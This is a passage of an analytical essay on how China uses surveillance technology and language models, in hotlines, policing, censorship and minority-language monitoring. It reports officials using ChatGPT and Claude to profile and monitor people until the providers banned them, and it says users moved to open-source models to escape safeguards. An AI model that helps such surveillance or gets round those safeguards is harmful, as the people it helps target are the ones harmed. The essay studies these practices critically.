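Protests may also move to another city. If workers with unpaid wages avoid a well-equipped city and gather outside the company's office in the next prefecture, a protest appears to have been prevented in the first city. Comparing the two cities then exaggerates the technology's benefit, because unrest falls in the city that has it and rises in the one that doesn't. The main analysis does not test for this, though it would be well worth doing.

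Local governments may also have had other reasons to buy surveillance equipment. CSIS's *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China* points out that an agency that doesn't spend its budget may get a smaller one next year, and that such equipment counts as a responsible purchase. This can't easily explain why purchases jumped after unrest, but it makes a contract poor evidence that anyone used the system much.

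CSIS nevertheless says the analysis proves that places with police AI were less likely to see unrest. The economists are more careful, writing that they "cannot directly estimate the effect", as MIT News' *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges* notes. They also warn against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI, though they add the word "yet". Their results make it likely that face recognition combined with cameras prevented a modest share of local unrest in the late 2010s, but don't settle whether this makes a regime last longer.

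### Blank paper

The protests of late 2022, which came after the period the study covers, were a much harder test. On 13 October a man hung banners on Sitong Bridge in Beijing calling for elections and the removal of Xi Jinping. Six weeks later, after the Ürümqi fire, crowds gathered in several cities. These included Beijing and Shanghai, which Beraja and colleagues single out as places with especially heavy surveillance.

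The system did not prevent these gatherings. Many of the protesters had probably never been on a police list. Deccan Herald's *How China's police used phones and faces to track protesters* explains that police had mostly used the technology on dissidents, ethnic minorities and migrant workers, and that this was the first time they had used it on large numbers of middle-class people in rich cities. The protests were also largely spontaneous, and software that predicts who will organise a protest has little to detect when people turn up because they saw a video of a fire.

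*Unveiling the Dynamics of Censorship, COVID-19 Regulations, and Protest* argues that censorship at first helped to contain anger over lockdowns, but later became a grievance itself and helped to set off the blank paper protests.

Afterwards the police were much more effective. A protester named Zhang had worn a balaclava and goggles in Beijing. When he thought plainclothes officers were following him, he hid in some bushes, changed his jacket and got away. The next day the police telephoned and told him that his phone had been in the area. Twenty minutes later three officers knocked on his door, although he had not told them where he lived. Another man had taken off his medical mask during the protest. Two days later an officer told him by phone that face recognition had identified him.

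Zhang's disguise worked against the cameras and the officers on foot, but not against phone records. Phone records also led police to people who had hardly taken part. *China fights lockdown protests by targeting smartphones* (Yang, 2022) quotes Wang Shengsheng, a lawyer helping more than 20 protesters, who said some people in Beijing had told her that police called them after they stopped only briefly at a protest. Police can ask a phone company which phones connected to a particular mast at a particular time. The results can easily include a neighbour or a passer-by, but one researcher told Yang that such errors matter little if the aim is to frighten people rather than convict them.

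Most of the people whom police summoned got a warning, but some fared much worse, as Global Voices' *Anti zero COVID white paper protesters face forced disappearance in China* (2023) reports. Police also used many older methods, such as relying on informants, stopping people on the street and in the subway to search their phones, and making them delete foreign apps such as Telegram. Wang told AFP, in Mizzima's *China police deploy high tech tools crush protests*, that police in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou seemed to be using very high-tech tools, unlike police in some other cities.

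Zhang was terrified and expected the visits to stop the protests from spreading. A researcher at Human Rights Watch thought some people would never demonstrate again and others would become committed activists. The visits probably deterred many people, but by then the protesters had already helped to end zero-covid. The ability to identify nearly everyone the next morning strongly deters people only if they know about it beforehand, and many of these protesters plainly did not.

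### The night ride to Kaifeng

Officials could easily see the crowds of students who cycled to Kaifeng in November 2024. The trend began that June, when four students from Zhengzhou rode about 50 kilometres through the night to the old imperial capital to eat soup dumplings. They posted about it, and other students copied them. By early November thousands were making the trip on hire bikes, and Kaifeng was offering them free entry to tourist sites.

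Officials had watched the rides for weeks with cameras and drones, according to Weber. They expected a large crowd on Friday 8 November. China Daily's *Henan puts brakes on student night cycling trend* (2024) shows that they had stationed extra police on the main road and put barriers between cars and bicycles. But between 100,000 and 200,000 people came, and KION reports that in some places riders filled all five car lanes.

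Weber counts the rides, along with the 2022 protests, as notable failures to prevent large crowds. That is only partly right for Kaifeng, because local officials did not try to prevent a crowd until the last day or two. They could see the riders but misjudged how fast the craze would grow. Counting the hire bikes heading east would have helped them predict this more than face recognition could.

They also did not know how to interpret the crowd. Most riders sang patriotic songs or waved the national flag. Global Voices' *Influx of student bike riders from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng overwhelm Chinese authorities* (2024) describes one who shouted "Long Live the Communist Party!" and another who carried a flag saying he was riding towards freedom. Police could probably have identified most of the riders, because people rent these bikes through phone accounts tied to their legal identities. But they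 could not have learned from a name whether the student with the flag was a dissident or just enjoying himself.

The authorities acted without waiting to see whether the students' mass bike ride would become political. The political scientist Diana Fu, pointing to high youth unemployment, said in Bangkok Post's *China U-turn on night biking craze shows obsession with control* that "any collective action by Chinese youth has the potential to become political". VOA's *Bike trek by thousands of Chinese students sparks tough response* (2024) reports that some universities told students that "anti-social elements" or "foreign adversaries" might have joined the ride.

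The next day, police closed the cycle lanes on the main road from four in the afternoon until noon on Sunday, as Shine reported. Three hire companies announced that their bikes would lock automatically if riders took them outside permitted areas. Many universities kept students on campus, and one reportedly issued exit passes only for urgent reasons. These measures ended the rides almost at once. They did not require face recognition, and they applied both to the few riders who might have worried the police and to the many who were riding to get dumplings. A graduate student from Shandong told VOA that it was like the pandemic again, when students had to scan their faces to leave campus.

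## Language models in government offices

Every day, residents tell the government what they want, which officials in Kaifeng could not learn about the students from their cameras. Residents often do this by dialling 12345, the number for local government hotlines. Beijing's hotline received about 25.8 million requests in 2025, according to China Daily's *AI and multilingual services empower Beijing's 12345 hotline* (2026). Somebody has to write down each request, sort it and find the right office, and language models are good at this kind of work.

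### From trials to a rush

Futian, a district of Shenzhen, launched a government language model built on Huawei's Pangu model in July 2023. By that December, at least 56 companies had put large models into Chinese government offices, according to the *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023) by CAICT, a state think tank. CAICT still described the country as in an "initial exploratory stage". Hotlines were an obvious place to start, since 88 percent of calls to Beijing's hotline in 2022 were simple requests for information. But the government's existing chatbots were weak. Lin (2023), in *How Generative-AI can be Effectively used in Government Chatbots*, found that Guangdong province's chatbots lagged well behind ChatGPT and Baidu's Ernie.

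DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. It is also open-weight, meaning that DeepSeek published its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run and alter it. A city could therefore install a strong Chinese model on its own machines and keep residents' records inside the government network.

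Longgang, another Shenzhen district, connected R1 to its systems in early February and offered it to more than 20,000 civil servants, as Shenzhen Daily's *DeepSeek-powered services accelerate smart governance* (2025) reports. The whole city government followed on 16 February. By early March, 72 provincial and city governments had deployed DeepSeek, according to a Chinese think tank's count cited in Thome's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (2025).

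Installing a model is quick, and this count does not measure how much anyone used it. Wang Lei, whose company sells AI systems to governments, compared a bare DeepSeek installation to a computer with Windows but no applications. In *City officials looking for DeepSeek help* (Ma, 2025), he said the real gains came from connecting the model to local rules and testing it thoroughly. Deployment could also cost millions of yuan, and Thome adds that many places lacked the computing power.

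Cost has since become much less of an obstacle for small tools. In 2026 an official in Beijing's Miyun district used AI to write a flood-control program that shows danger spots, rainfall and the relocation of residents. The program took him about a month and cost just over 20 yuan (US$3), according to People's Daily's *China harnesses AI to improve grassroots governance* (2026).

### One complaint

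Suppose a decorator in Shenzhen calls 12345 because a contractor owes her three months' wages. Software transcribes the call, and a language model drafts a title and summary for the operator to correct.

The model then suggests a category. Shenzhen has 18 main categories of complaint and more than 4,000 subcategories, which few operators could memorise. The decorator may say only that her boss has stopped answering his phone, but the model can usually classify the complaint as unpaid wages.

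The system finds the relevant rules through retrieval-augmented generation. Software has already turned passages from laws, service guides and old cases into lists of numbers, much as face recognition does with faces. The software picks out the passages closest to the decorator's problem and gives them to the model along with her question. The model can then answer from current local rules instead of from what it learned in training. The answer can still be wrong if the software retrieves an outdated rule or the model misreads a current one.

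Shenzhen's public chatbot draws on more than 90,000 policy documents and 680,000 questions and answers. *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況*, a fact sheet by the Hong Kong Legislative Council Secretariat (2025) for legislators about to visit the city, reports that nearly 90 percent of the chatbot's answers were accurate in tests. An error rate of about one in ten is tolerable for questions about opening hours, but not when a wrong answer could make someone miss the deadline for a wage claim.

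Next, the model recommends an office. The decorator's case might belong to the labour bureau or to the department that supervises building sites. If the case goes to the wrong one, it comes back and she waits longer. An official at the right office investigates, and a model can help draft the reply.

Under rules that Futian issued in September 2024, AI output takes effect only after a named official, called a "human guardian", confirms it. Software can also make the follow-up call to ask whether the complainant is satisfied. But the labour bureau still has to find the contractor and press him to pay.

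The call also leaves a record with a summary, a category and an outcome. Officials have kept such records for years, but they had to read through thousands of them to learn anything from them. Futian's staff used to spend up to a month sorting complaints and tracing their causes. A newer system does this with a single command, according to China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026).

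### What the cities report

The best-known case is Futian's 70 "digital employees", which went into service in February 2025 and are, according to the Hong Kong fact sheet, 70 accounts on one system. The district says they have 11 main tasks in 240 service scenarios, including document processing, emergency management and attracting investment. Longgang had ten models running locally and 40 applications, including a writing assistant and a tool for routing complaints.

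Futian reports that its system corrects document formats with more than 95 percent accuracy and cuts review time by 90 percent. Chinese officials care a great deal about document formats, but correct formatting does not make a report's content accurate. The district also claims that accuracy in handling residents' requests rose from 70 to 95 percent, but it did not explain what counted as accurate, which makes the figure much less useful.

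Two newspapers seem to apply another of Futian's figures to different tasks. In *AI 'employees' help streamline city services*, a district spokeswoman told Wang (2025) that producing a government circular now took minutes instead of five days. Shenzhen Daily reports the same saving for tailoring administrative services to individual needs.

Guangzhou's city government reported that AI had cut the average wait on its hotline by 43 percent and raised routing accuracy to 97 percent. These figures appear in China Daily's *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech* (2025), published 29 days after DeepSeek released R1. The city credited DeepSeek and "other new technologies", some of which it had used for much longer. The figures may well be right, but we can't learn much from them about what R1 achieved.

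China Daily's *Integration of DeepSeek into office system boosts efficiency in Haizhu* (2025) reported that the time needed to handle a hotline request in Guangzhou's Haizhu district fell from five minutes to under ten seconds. But a Beijing operator said in October 2026 that each request took him about five minutes with AI. The Haizhu figure probably covers only the model's analysis, while the operator was describing all his work on a request.

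The most believable gains are in routing complaints. Zhang Shijia, technical head of the hotline in Liaoning province, told Ma that staff had picked the right lead department for about 85 percent of complaints and that DeepSeek raised this to over 95 percent. If these figures are right, misrouted complaints fell by about two thirds. A model that has seen many earlier cases should be good at this, and mistakes show up quickly because the wrong office sends the case back.

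All these figures come from the governments that run the systems, and their self-evaluations are not very demanding. Guangzhou's data bureau gave the hotline 99.87 points out of 100 in its performance review for 2023.

A survey by researchers at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou comes closer to an independent check. *Why Deepseek Appeasing Karens is Key to CCP Stability*, by the pseudonymous writer Soon Kueh, summarises its results for 36 major cities. Only 14 offered an AI service on their hotline websites, and only five of those services could file a complaint. Of 28 cities with hotline apps, nine had an AI assistant, and three of those assistants could file a complaint. The researchers found the systems poor at solving problems and frustrating to use. Models have improved a lot since then, so a new survey might find better results, but Shenzhen and Guangzhou were clearly not typical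 in 2025.

Thome found no widespread reports of outages or failures in government services by March 2025. This is mildly reassuring, though Chinese local governments seldom publicize their failures. A more ordinary problem is unnecessary paperwork. *不能依靠AI当"笔杆子"* (谢 2026), a November 2026 commentary in Sichuan Daily, quoted a local official who could generate a report of several thousand words from a few prompts but felt that it lacked anything of real value. Using a model to save an official a day of writing may just give their superior more to read.

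### National rules

On 10 October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration and the NDRC published national guidance, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). It lists 13 uses in four areas:

- **Public services:** answering questions, helping with applications and matching people to policies that benefit them.
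- **Social governance:** inspecting infrastructure through cameras and drones, assisting law enforcement and predicting market risks.
- **Office work:** drafting documents, finding information and assigning tasks.
- **Decision support:** disaster warnings, emergency response, policy assessment and project review.

The national guidance allows models to play only a "supportive" role. Departments must warn users about the models' limits, label AI output and check the models' answers to the public. They can check answers through human review, automatic controls or a comparison of several models' output. Unlike Futian's rules, the guidance does not require a person to approve every answer.

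Officials may not put state secrets, work secrets or sensitive information into models that lack clearance for classified material. Regulators also worry that someone could combine many harmless records into a sensitive one. The ban will fairly soon limit any office that wants a model to draw on all its information.

The guidance is also meant to stop the waste that followed the rush to DeepSeek. Under it, counties and lower levels of government should generally use the models of the governments above them instead of building their own, partly to avoid "model silos". The regulators warn against "digital formalism", meaning showy technology, duplicate systems, forced use and repeated demands for the same data. They suggest that governments pay companies according to use, which would make it harder to overspend on chatbots that nobody uses.

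The document calls itself a "basic reference" and sets no penalties. Its limit on the role of models is also hard to reconcile with its encouragement of AI agents. Two months later, the CAICT and Peking University report *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025) described agents that could make their own decisions within set rules, for example when checking documents or starting an approval. The report predicted that they would develop into "virtual civil servants", but said that current use was mostly scattered trials.

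Futian introduced an agent version of its AI Intelligent Employee in March 2026. It can break a job into steps, carry them out and correct its own errors. For a change to a public hygiene licence, it downloads seven documents, checks them and gives staff a report within minutes. A manual check could take a working day. Wei (2026), in *Futian unveils AI Intelligent Employee 2.0*, notes that the district was still testing the system at community service points.

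The system adapts OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Within days of the launch, government agencies and state-owned companies elsewhere received warnings not to install OpenClaw on office computers, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Futian runs its version inside the government network, so it may not have broken any rule. But an agent that can open files and operate other software can do much more damage than a chatbot if someone tricks it.

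Human approval may also become a weaker check as agents improve. An official who has seen a hundred correct reports will probably read the next one less carefully, and their main role then is to take the blame for mistakes.

### Consent or monitoring

Soon Kueh argues that better handling of complaints helps keep the Party in power. Most complaints concern potholes, noise or heating and don't threaten anyone powerful. If officials fix these problems early, fewer people become angry enough to petition or protest. Local officials have strong reasons to try, because unrest can end their careers and a record of solved complaints looks good in a performance review. Language models should help them handle complaints faster.

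Beijing's hotline gives this argument some support. In its early years it resolved barely half of requests to callers' satisfaction. *One number, and the city answers* (Tao and Peng, 2026), an article in Beijing Review, reports that both the resolution rate and the satisfaction rate passed 97 percent in 2025. People also use the hotline far more than they did in 2019, which would be unlikely if calling were pointless.

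But language models can't explain most of this. Beijing started its reform in 2019 by giving each complaint a deadline and a responsible department. Tao and Peng describe parked bicycles blocking the roads outside a subway station. The local government tried 11 remedies before it built a four-storey bicycle park. AI could have sorted those complaints in seconds, but that wouldn't have cleared the roads. The satisfaction rate is also suspiciously high, since officials whose superiors judge them by such numbers have a strong incentive to inflate them.

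Even residents who are truly satisfied with a hotline may not support the Party. A resident may be pleased about a repaired street lamp and still furious about a demolished house. Soon Kueh accepts that it can still be dangerous to make complaints that threaten powerful local officials. These complaints are also the most likely to lead to serious opposition, and routing them faster does little to resolve them.

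The records that improve service can also help officials watch the people who complain. Under draft rules in 广州市政务服务数据管理局's *广州12345政府服务热线管理办法实施细则*, callers to the Guangzhou hotline may generally stay anonymous, but anyone who wants help with a dispute must give a name, identity number and contact details. The hotline will refuse the case if the caller asks to keep these confidential. It has good reason to ask for them, since nobody can mediate between a contractor and an unknown worker, but they also make the complaint easy to link to other records. Haizhu has used more than a million hotline complaints to train its model, according to *AI公文辅助助手上线 "AI合伙人"上岗* (卫, 2025).

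A labour project in Shenzhen most openly combines helping the public with monitoring it. The city's list of government AI projects, *政务领域人工智能应用场景清单*, describes a system that will give about 500,000 people in labour disputes free legal advice at any hour and help them write arbitration claims. It will also give officials "intelligent control" of key cases and monitor cases for risk. "Key" could mean cases that are large or legally difficult, or cases in which many workers at the same employer are starting to talk to each other.

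The translators of CAICT's 2023 report suspected that local governments were already using language models to strengthen surveillance, but they inferred this from motive, since so many local governments want to spot unrest early. Later evidence from civil offices, which excludes police use, shows that these offices can search complaints much more easily and that some plan to look for risks in the complaints. It includes no documented case of a civil office's language model leading officials to someone they then silenced.

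The evidence so far best supports a modest improvement in service, mainly in sorting, searching and paperwork. There is no comparable evidence that these offices have gained greater consent or closer monitoring, though monitoring needs fewer further steps. The labour bureau has to recover the decorator's wages to win her consent, but it can monitor her just by searching the complaint she has already filed. While doing so, it can also look up everyone else who has complained about the same contractor.

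## Language models in policing and the monitoring of speech

Police and intelligence officers have more reason than a labour bureau to search what people have said and filed. They also hold far more footage, interview notes and messages than they can watch or read. Earlier police software could match a face or find a keyword in this material, but officers had to do the reading themselves.

### Finding out who hung a banner

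Suppose someone hangs a protest banner from a footbridge at night, and the police want to know who did it. A language model could help them with four jobs.

Police looking for someone who carried a banner might start with footage from 200 nearby cameras. If they have no photograph of a suspect, face recognition has nothing to compare with the footage, so an officer types a description instead, such as "person carrying a long roll of cloth". Like face recognition, the search software compares lists of numbers, but engineers have trained its model on captioned pictures so that it can match pictures with descriptions. The software ranks the clips by how closely they match, and the officer watches the top ones. Many will show people with rugs or fishing rods, and the search fails if the banner was in a rucksack. A text-only model, such as DeepSeek's R1, needs other software to describe the footage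 first.

The police also have interviews with street cleaners, a list of phones that were near the bridge, hotel records and old reports on local petitioners. A language model can pull the names, times and places from these documents into one timeline. The case officer should check the timeline against the originals before questioning anyone. The typical error is a false link, such as merging two men called Wang Wei into one man who complained about a demolition and then stayed at a hotel near the bridge.

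Officers may want to read what people are writing to each other. If someone hangs a protest banner from a bridge, a keyword filter can find messages that name the bridge, but it misses one asking who saw the washing that somebody hung out last night. Officers can give a language model the messages, some context and written instructions. The model scores each message for political sensitivity and gives a reason, and a person reviews the doubtful cases. The model may mistake a joke for a threat, and it does worst with newly invented phrases.

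Meanwhile, the city's leaders want to know how the public is reacting. The police collect several thousand posts. A model groups them by topic, estimates the mood and drafts a one-page brief, which an analyst edits and sends to superiors. The brief can easily make the views of a few busy accounts look widespread. Censors may also have deleted the angriest posts before the police collected them.

A person makes the final decision in all four jobs, but superiors can discourage that person from disagreeing with the software. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) describes an AI system for prosecutors in Shanghai. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case after the system recommends prosecution has to explain why and fill in an approval form. In Xinjiang, police had orders to follow an older surveillance system without question, even though glitches caused it to mislabel some people as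 "high risk".

### Advertised, proposed, bought and used

All four jobs are technically possible today. It is harder to find out which of them Chinese police do with language models, because the evidence varies widely in strength. Only records of officers at work show what they use. Tenders show what an office was willing to pay for, advertisements show what companies hope to sell, and articles in police journals show what researchers would like to build.

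Advertisements are the most striking evidence, but also the least reliable. At a police technology fair in Beijing in June 2026, the camera maker Tiandy showed a device that measures the heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen of up to six people at once while they stand in front of it for about ten seconds. Zhang (2026), in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*, reports that Tiandy claimed more than 90 percent accuracy and recommended the camera for areas where detainees wait for interrogation. The camera could also detect officers who left a detainee unattended or questioned one alone, which may interest police chiefs more than the health readings. Vendors at the fair also showed analysis by language models, and companies promised that their equipment would let police forces manage with fewer people.

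Companies make similar claims about monitoring opinion. Eefung, a software firm in Changsha, says its system makes analysts more than ten times as efficient at producing reports on public opinion. This is a sales claim, though it may be true of the time spent typing the reports.

Proposals in police journals are more ambitious. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) cites articles that recommend using DeepSeek to predict trouble from traffic, online behaviour and population data. Others recommend using it to write incident reports and advise officers on the street. One article describes it as part of a "new-type public security combat power".

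Patents are proposals too, but they are often more specific. China Media Project describes one from a law university in Chongqing that would put cameras and noise sensors in places where petitioners meet officials. The system would warn police when someone became agitated. It would also rate people as high risk if they had posted more than three inflammatory comments in a month, had lacked steady work for over a year or had stayed at home for at least seven days. These rules would flag many people who are merely unemployed, ill or depressed. A state laboratory in Henan proposed using language models to automate the monitoring of groups such as migrant workers and people on parole.

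Tenders are better evidence because they involve money, but few of the known ones are for police language models. In 2023 Baidu won a tender from a town in Shanghai's Pudong district for a platform that would, among other things, raise an alarm when crowds gathered, which is a task for image recognition. ASPI notes that Pudong had not announced how its wider "City Brain", which combines data from across the district, uses language models. The clearest tenders for DeepSeek come from the army. Cheung and Lau found dozens of military procurement documents from a six-month period for tools based on DeepSeek's models.

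Courts and prosecutors seem to have adopted language models earlier than the police. By October 2024, 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts, had installed Spark, a language model from the voice-recognition company iFlyTek.

Many police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had connected DeepSeek to their systems. One in Weiyuan County, in the north-western province of Gansu, wrote on WeChat that its platform could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles. Such announcements deserve little trust because police bureaus, like city offices, may install a model without using it. ASPI warns that officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate, and it did not examine their claims in detail. It judged that generative AI, which includes language models, was still at a relatively early stage in these surveillance systems.

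Cheung and Lau similarly concluded in October 2025 that most police applications of DeepSeek were still pilots and that officers mostly used it to draft documents and do other basic tasks. This is plausible, but their source for the claim about drafting is a book that Pei published in 2024, before R1 existed. The claim is therefore better read as an informed guess, based on how labour-intensive Chinese policing was, than as an observation of officers using DeepSeek.

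### What officials typed into American chatbots

The best evidence of actual use comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, because they can see what people type into their models. Neither company offers its chatbot in China, but some people there use them anyway with software that hides their location.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a banned user who wanted plans and promotional material for a social media "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms for extremist, ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client. Another user, probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a warning system about Uyghurs that would compare transport bookings with police records and alert officials when people they considered high-risk were travelling. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone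 built either system, so these cases are evidence of proposals rather than of surveillance by language model.

A later case comes closer to everyday police work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an account linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose user mainly asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", campaigns to harass and silence the Party's critics in China and abroad. One report mentioned 300 operators in a single province. Another claimed that teams there had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The reports described AI as a regular tool for monitoring and profiling people, and for translation and writing.

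OpenAI matched several of the campaigns to real posts online but could not verify the claims about the Chinese models. Some of the user's figures are believable because they are unflattering. One unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, but fewer than 150 received more than 300 shares or comments. The case fits the October 2025 judgement fairly well, since it involves experiments with models, much drafting and hundreds of human operators.

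OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (June 2026) describes accounts whose users wrote like people in the public security system. They asked ChatGPT to assess the risk that protests, petitioning or crowd movements in Shanghai posed to public opinion. They also asked it to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download videos for analysis and send warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but did not suggest how to collect it. OpenAI could not establish who employed these users.

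Anthropic found much more advanced use. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), one of them involved a Chinese intelligence office for religious affairs that had replaced many teams of analysts with a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

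Chinese officials used Claude, Anthropic's model, to judge how politically sensitive people's posts were and to pick out possible targets for "control". "Control" could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring of a person's movements and communications. A state security bureau had written an internal manual on using AI for surveillance. Other officials used Claude to automate daily intelligence reports and to query government surveillance databases.

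These cases make part of the October 2025 judgement out of date. An office that produces thousands of investigations a month is no longer running a pilot, and using a model to choose whom to question goes well beyond drafting. But the clearest cases involve intelligence bodies, whose analysts already did this kind of work, so they don't show that an ordinary county police station works this way. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable, and warns that they are not typical.

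American companies can see only the officials who use American models. They cannot see what a police bureau does with DeepSeek on its own computers, so their reports could miss most of the activity. Officials who use a foreign chatbot may also be unusually keen on AI, in which case the reports would make their colleagues' use of AI look more advanced than it is.

The number of investigations does not measure their quality. If ten people completed 3,000 a month, for example, they would have about 35 working minutes for each. That may be enough time to read a summary, but not to check the posts and records behind it.

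### The censors who still have jobs

Internet companies do much of the monitoring of speech because the law makes them responsible for what their users post. To study how they do it, ASPI examined corporate filings, procurement documents and job advertisements. It also tested Chinese and American models on 200 images likely to trigger censorship. Baidu's Ernie showed clear signs of censorship, while the results for DeepSeek were inconclusive for technical reasons. The test measured what the models would tell a user about an image, so it does not show how well a platform can detect banned images.

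ASPI found that AI now carries out much of China's online censorship, often deleting posts within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built systems for this and sell them to smaller companies that have the same legal duties but less money and expertise. Tencent's software gives users risk scores and penalizes repeated violations more severely. It can also check group messages in workplace chat programs. Baidu's software sorts material into high-risk and ordinary queues for human reviewers, then uses their decisions to train the model. Platforms can also leave a post up but show it to very few people.

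The companies still need people to review content. ASPI examined about 100 advertisements for these jobs from 2025. Employers wanted "political acumen" and a good sense of what might become news, and most often offered 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (US$420 to $840). They also expected reviewers to report the software's mistakes and explain new slang to the engineers, which helps automate the reviewers' own work. ASPI expects future advances to reduce the need for human reviewers.

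These advertisements show that companies were still hiring censors, but not whether they employed more or fewer than before. Comparing them with advertisements from 2020 would give much better evidence of what AI has changed.

In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), Nathan Law, a democracy activist and former Hong Kong legislator, argues that human censors might remain necessary because of what scholars call the "authoritarian data problem". When people censor themselves or speak in code, they leave fewer examples of dissent for software to learn from. Posts from X or Facebook can only partly fill the gap, because people on those platforms write about Chinese politics differently.

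Coded language is a bigger problem for older software than for language models. Older classifiers needed large numbers of posts that people had labelled as acceptable or banned. A language model can apply a written rule after seeing a few examples, or none. Somebody still has to notice that people are using "washing" as code for a banner, but the model can then look for new variations by itself.

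Law also describes what happened after microphones caught Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about immortality. The message vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. When another user tried the same phrase, the app blocked it automatically. This shows how quickly censorship can reach private conversations, but a simple list of banned phrases could have blocked these messages. Observers usually cannot tell from a missing message whether a language model was involved.

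### Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean

Censorship software works much less well in China's minority languages. ASPI reports that DeepSeek and other large commercial models perform poorly in these languages, and that companies have little reason to improve them. China has about 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans, 6 million Mongolians and 1.7 million Koreans. Many do not read their group's language, but that still leaves millions of people whose posts the usual systems can't filter properly.

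The state is therefore funding the work itself. In 2023 the education ministry set up a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing, which develops language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. The laboratory openly aims to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform". The platform would collect text, pictures, emoticons and videos, identify what people are discussing, estimate their mood and give officials early warning. The researchers also want to use it on countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Mongolian, for instance, is spoken in both China and Mongolia.

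In June 2025 the Party committee and government of Lhasa, Tibet's capital, announced a programme to develop Tibetan language models, partly to support the city's "long-term stability". That September, the Tibetan branch of the phone company China Mobile sought a contractor to move a Tibetan language model onto Huawei servers. Phayul's *China accelerates DeepZang AI upgrades under ‘ethnic integration’ agenda* (2026) reports that work on DeepZang, a Tibetan-language AI system, sped up in the autumn of 2026.

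The China Mobile tender is good evidence that a Tibetan model existed and that someone was willing to pay to run it, but it does not show what the model was for. The laboratory's platform is a research goal, and ASPI found no police force using it. Meanwhile, companies were still advertising for human reviewers who could read Uyghur and Tibetan.

Officials have had more reason to want such tools since July 2026, when China's Ethnic Unity Law took effect. The law makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching, forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity, and directs local governments to improve their early warning of ethnic "risks". Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, expect AI to help enforce the law by finding forbidden content, learning minority languages well enough to do so, and producing both approved material and intelligence on people the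 state wants to watch.

Researchers who tested language models conclude that AI is weaker at finding forbidden content than most observers assume. Models they tested would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian when asked. They also found that the Chinese state had made progress in gathering minority-language data, but that this had not yet improved the commercial models people use.

The hate speech test shows a gap in the models' safeguards, which does not necessarily mean the models can't be used to monitor Kazakh speakers. A model that can write a convincing insult in Kazakh must know some Kazakh, and police might be able to use that knowledge to sort posts. A more useful test would give the models several hundred real posts, have Kazakh speakers judge the same posts, and count the disagreements.

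The law may eventually help the monitors more than any new model does, because children taught in Mandarin will probably write more of their messages in it, and existing software already processes Mandarin well.

### Faster work and promised warnings

The clearest measured change is that a few people can do more work. The religious affairs office is the best example, though it is only one office. Prosecutors in Anhui province also report that an AI system introduced in April 2025 for common offences, such as theft and dangerous driving, cut the time they needed to review a case by 50 to 70 percent.

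Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI makes surveillance cheaper and more efficient but does not fundamentally change whom governments target. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but Klein has seen other users move to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards hindered them. The surveillance cases did not involve Anthropic's most powerful models, so Chinese agencies could probably do much of the same work with DeepSeek or Qwen.

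Systems to predict protests, score petitioners, track Uyghur travellers and automatically monitor minority languages have still mostly only been announced or proposed. There are no published figures on how many protests such systems have correctly predicted, or on how many people police have questioned because a model wrongly flagged a joke.

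## What rulers can learn from machines

Language models let a small office read a great deal of what people write. But autocrats who punish dissent and bad news have an information problem that is much older than computers. People who fear the state don't write down everything they think, and officials who fear their superiors don't report everything they know, so these rulers receive false reports about both their subjects and their officials.

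### What subjects hide

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a "dictator's dilemma" in the 1990s. A dictator can frighten people into obedience, but frightened people also praise him, so he can't tell how many really support him. Wintrobe expected such a ruler to overpay his supporters, partly because he could never be sure of them.

Another economist, Timur Kuran, studied the people being ruled. He used the term preference falsification for people's habit of hiding political views that would be risky to express. In 1991 he used it to explain why almost nobody had foreseen the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989.

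In Kuran's model, each person joins a protest once enough others have joined. Suppose one person in a group of ten will protest alone. The second and third will each join only if two others are already protesting, the fourth needs three, and so on up to the ninth, who needs eight. The tenth will never join. The ruler therefore sees one protester and nine quiet people. If the second person becomes slightly angrier and now needs only one companion, he joins, which brings in the third, then the fourth, until nine of the ten are protesting.

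It is especially dangerous to a ruler when people learn what others think. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a paper on censorship in language models, argues that information threatens authoritarian regimes when it creates shared expectations, and not simply because it criticises the government. A ruler would like to know what people think without letting them find out about each other. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, says this is why autocrats run opinion polls that only officials may read. China's 12345 hotlines have the same advantage, since a complaint reaches the government but not the other callers.

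### The arithmetic of hidden opposition

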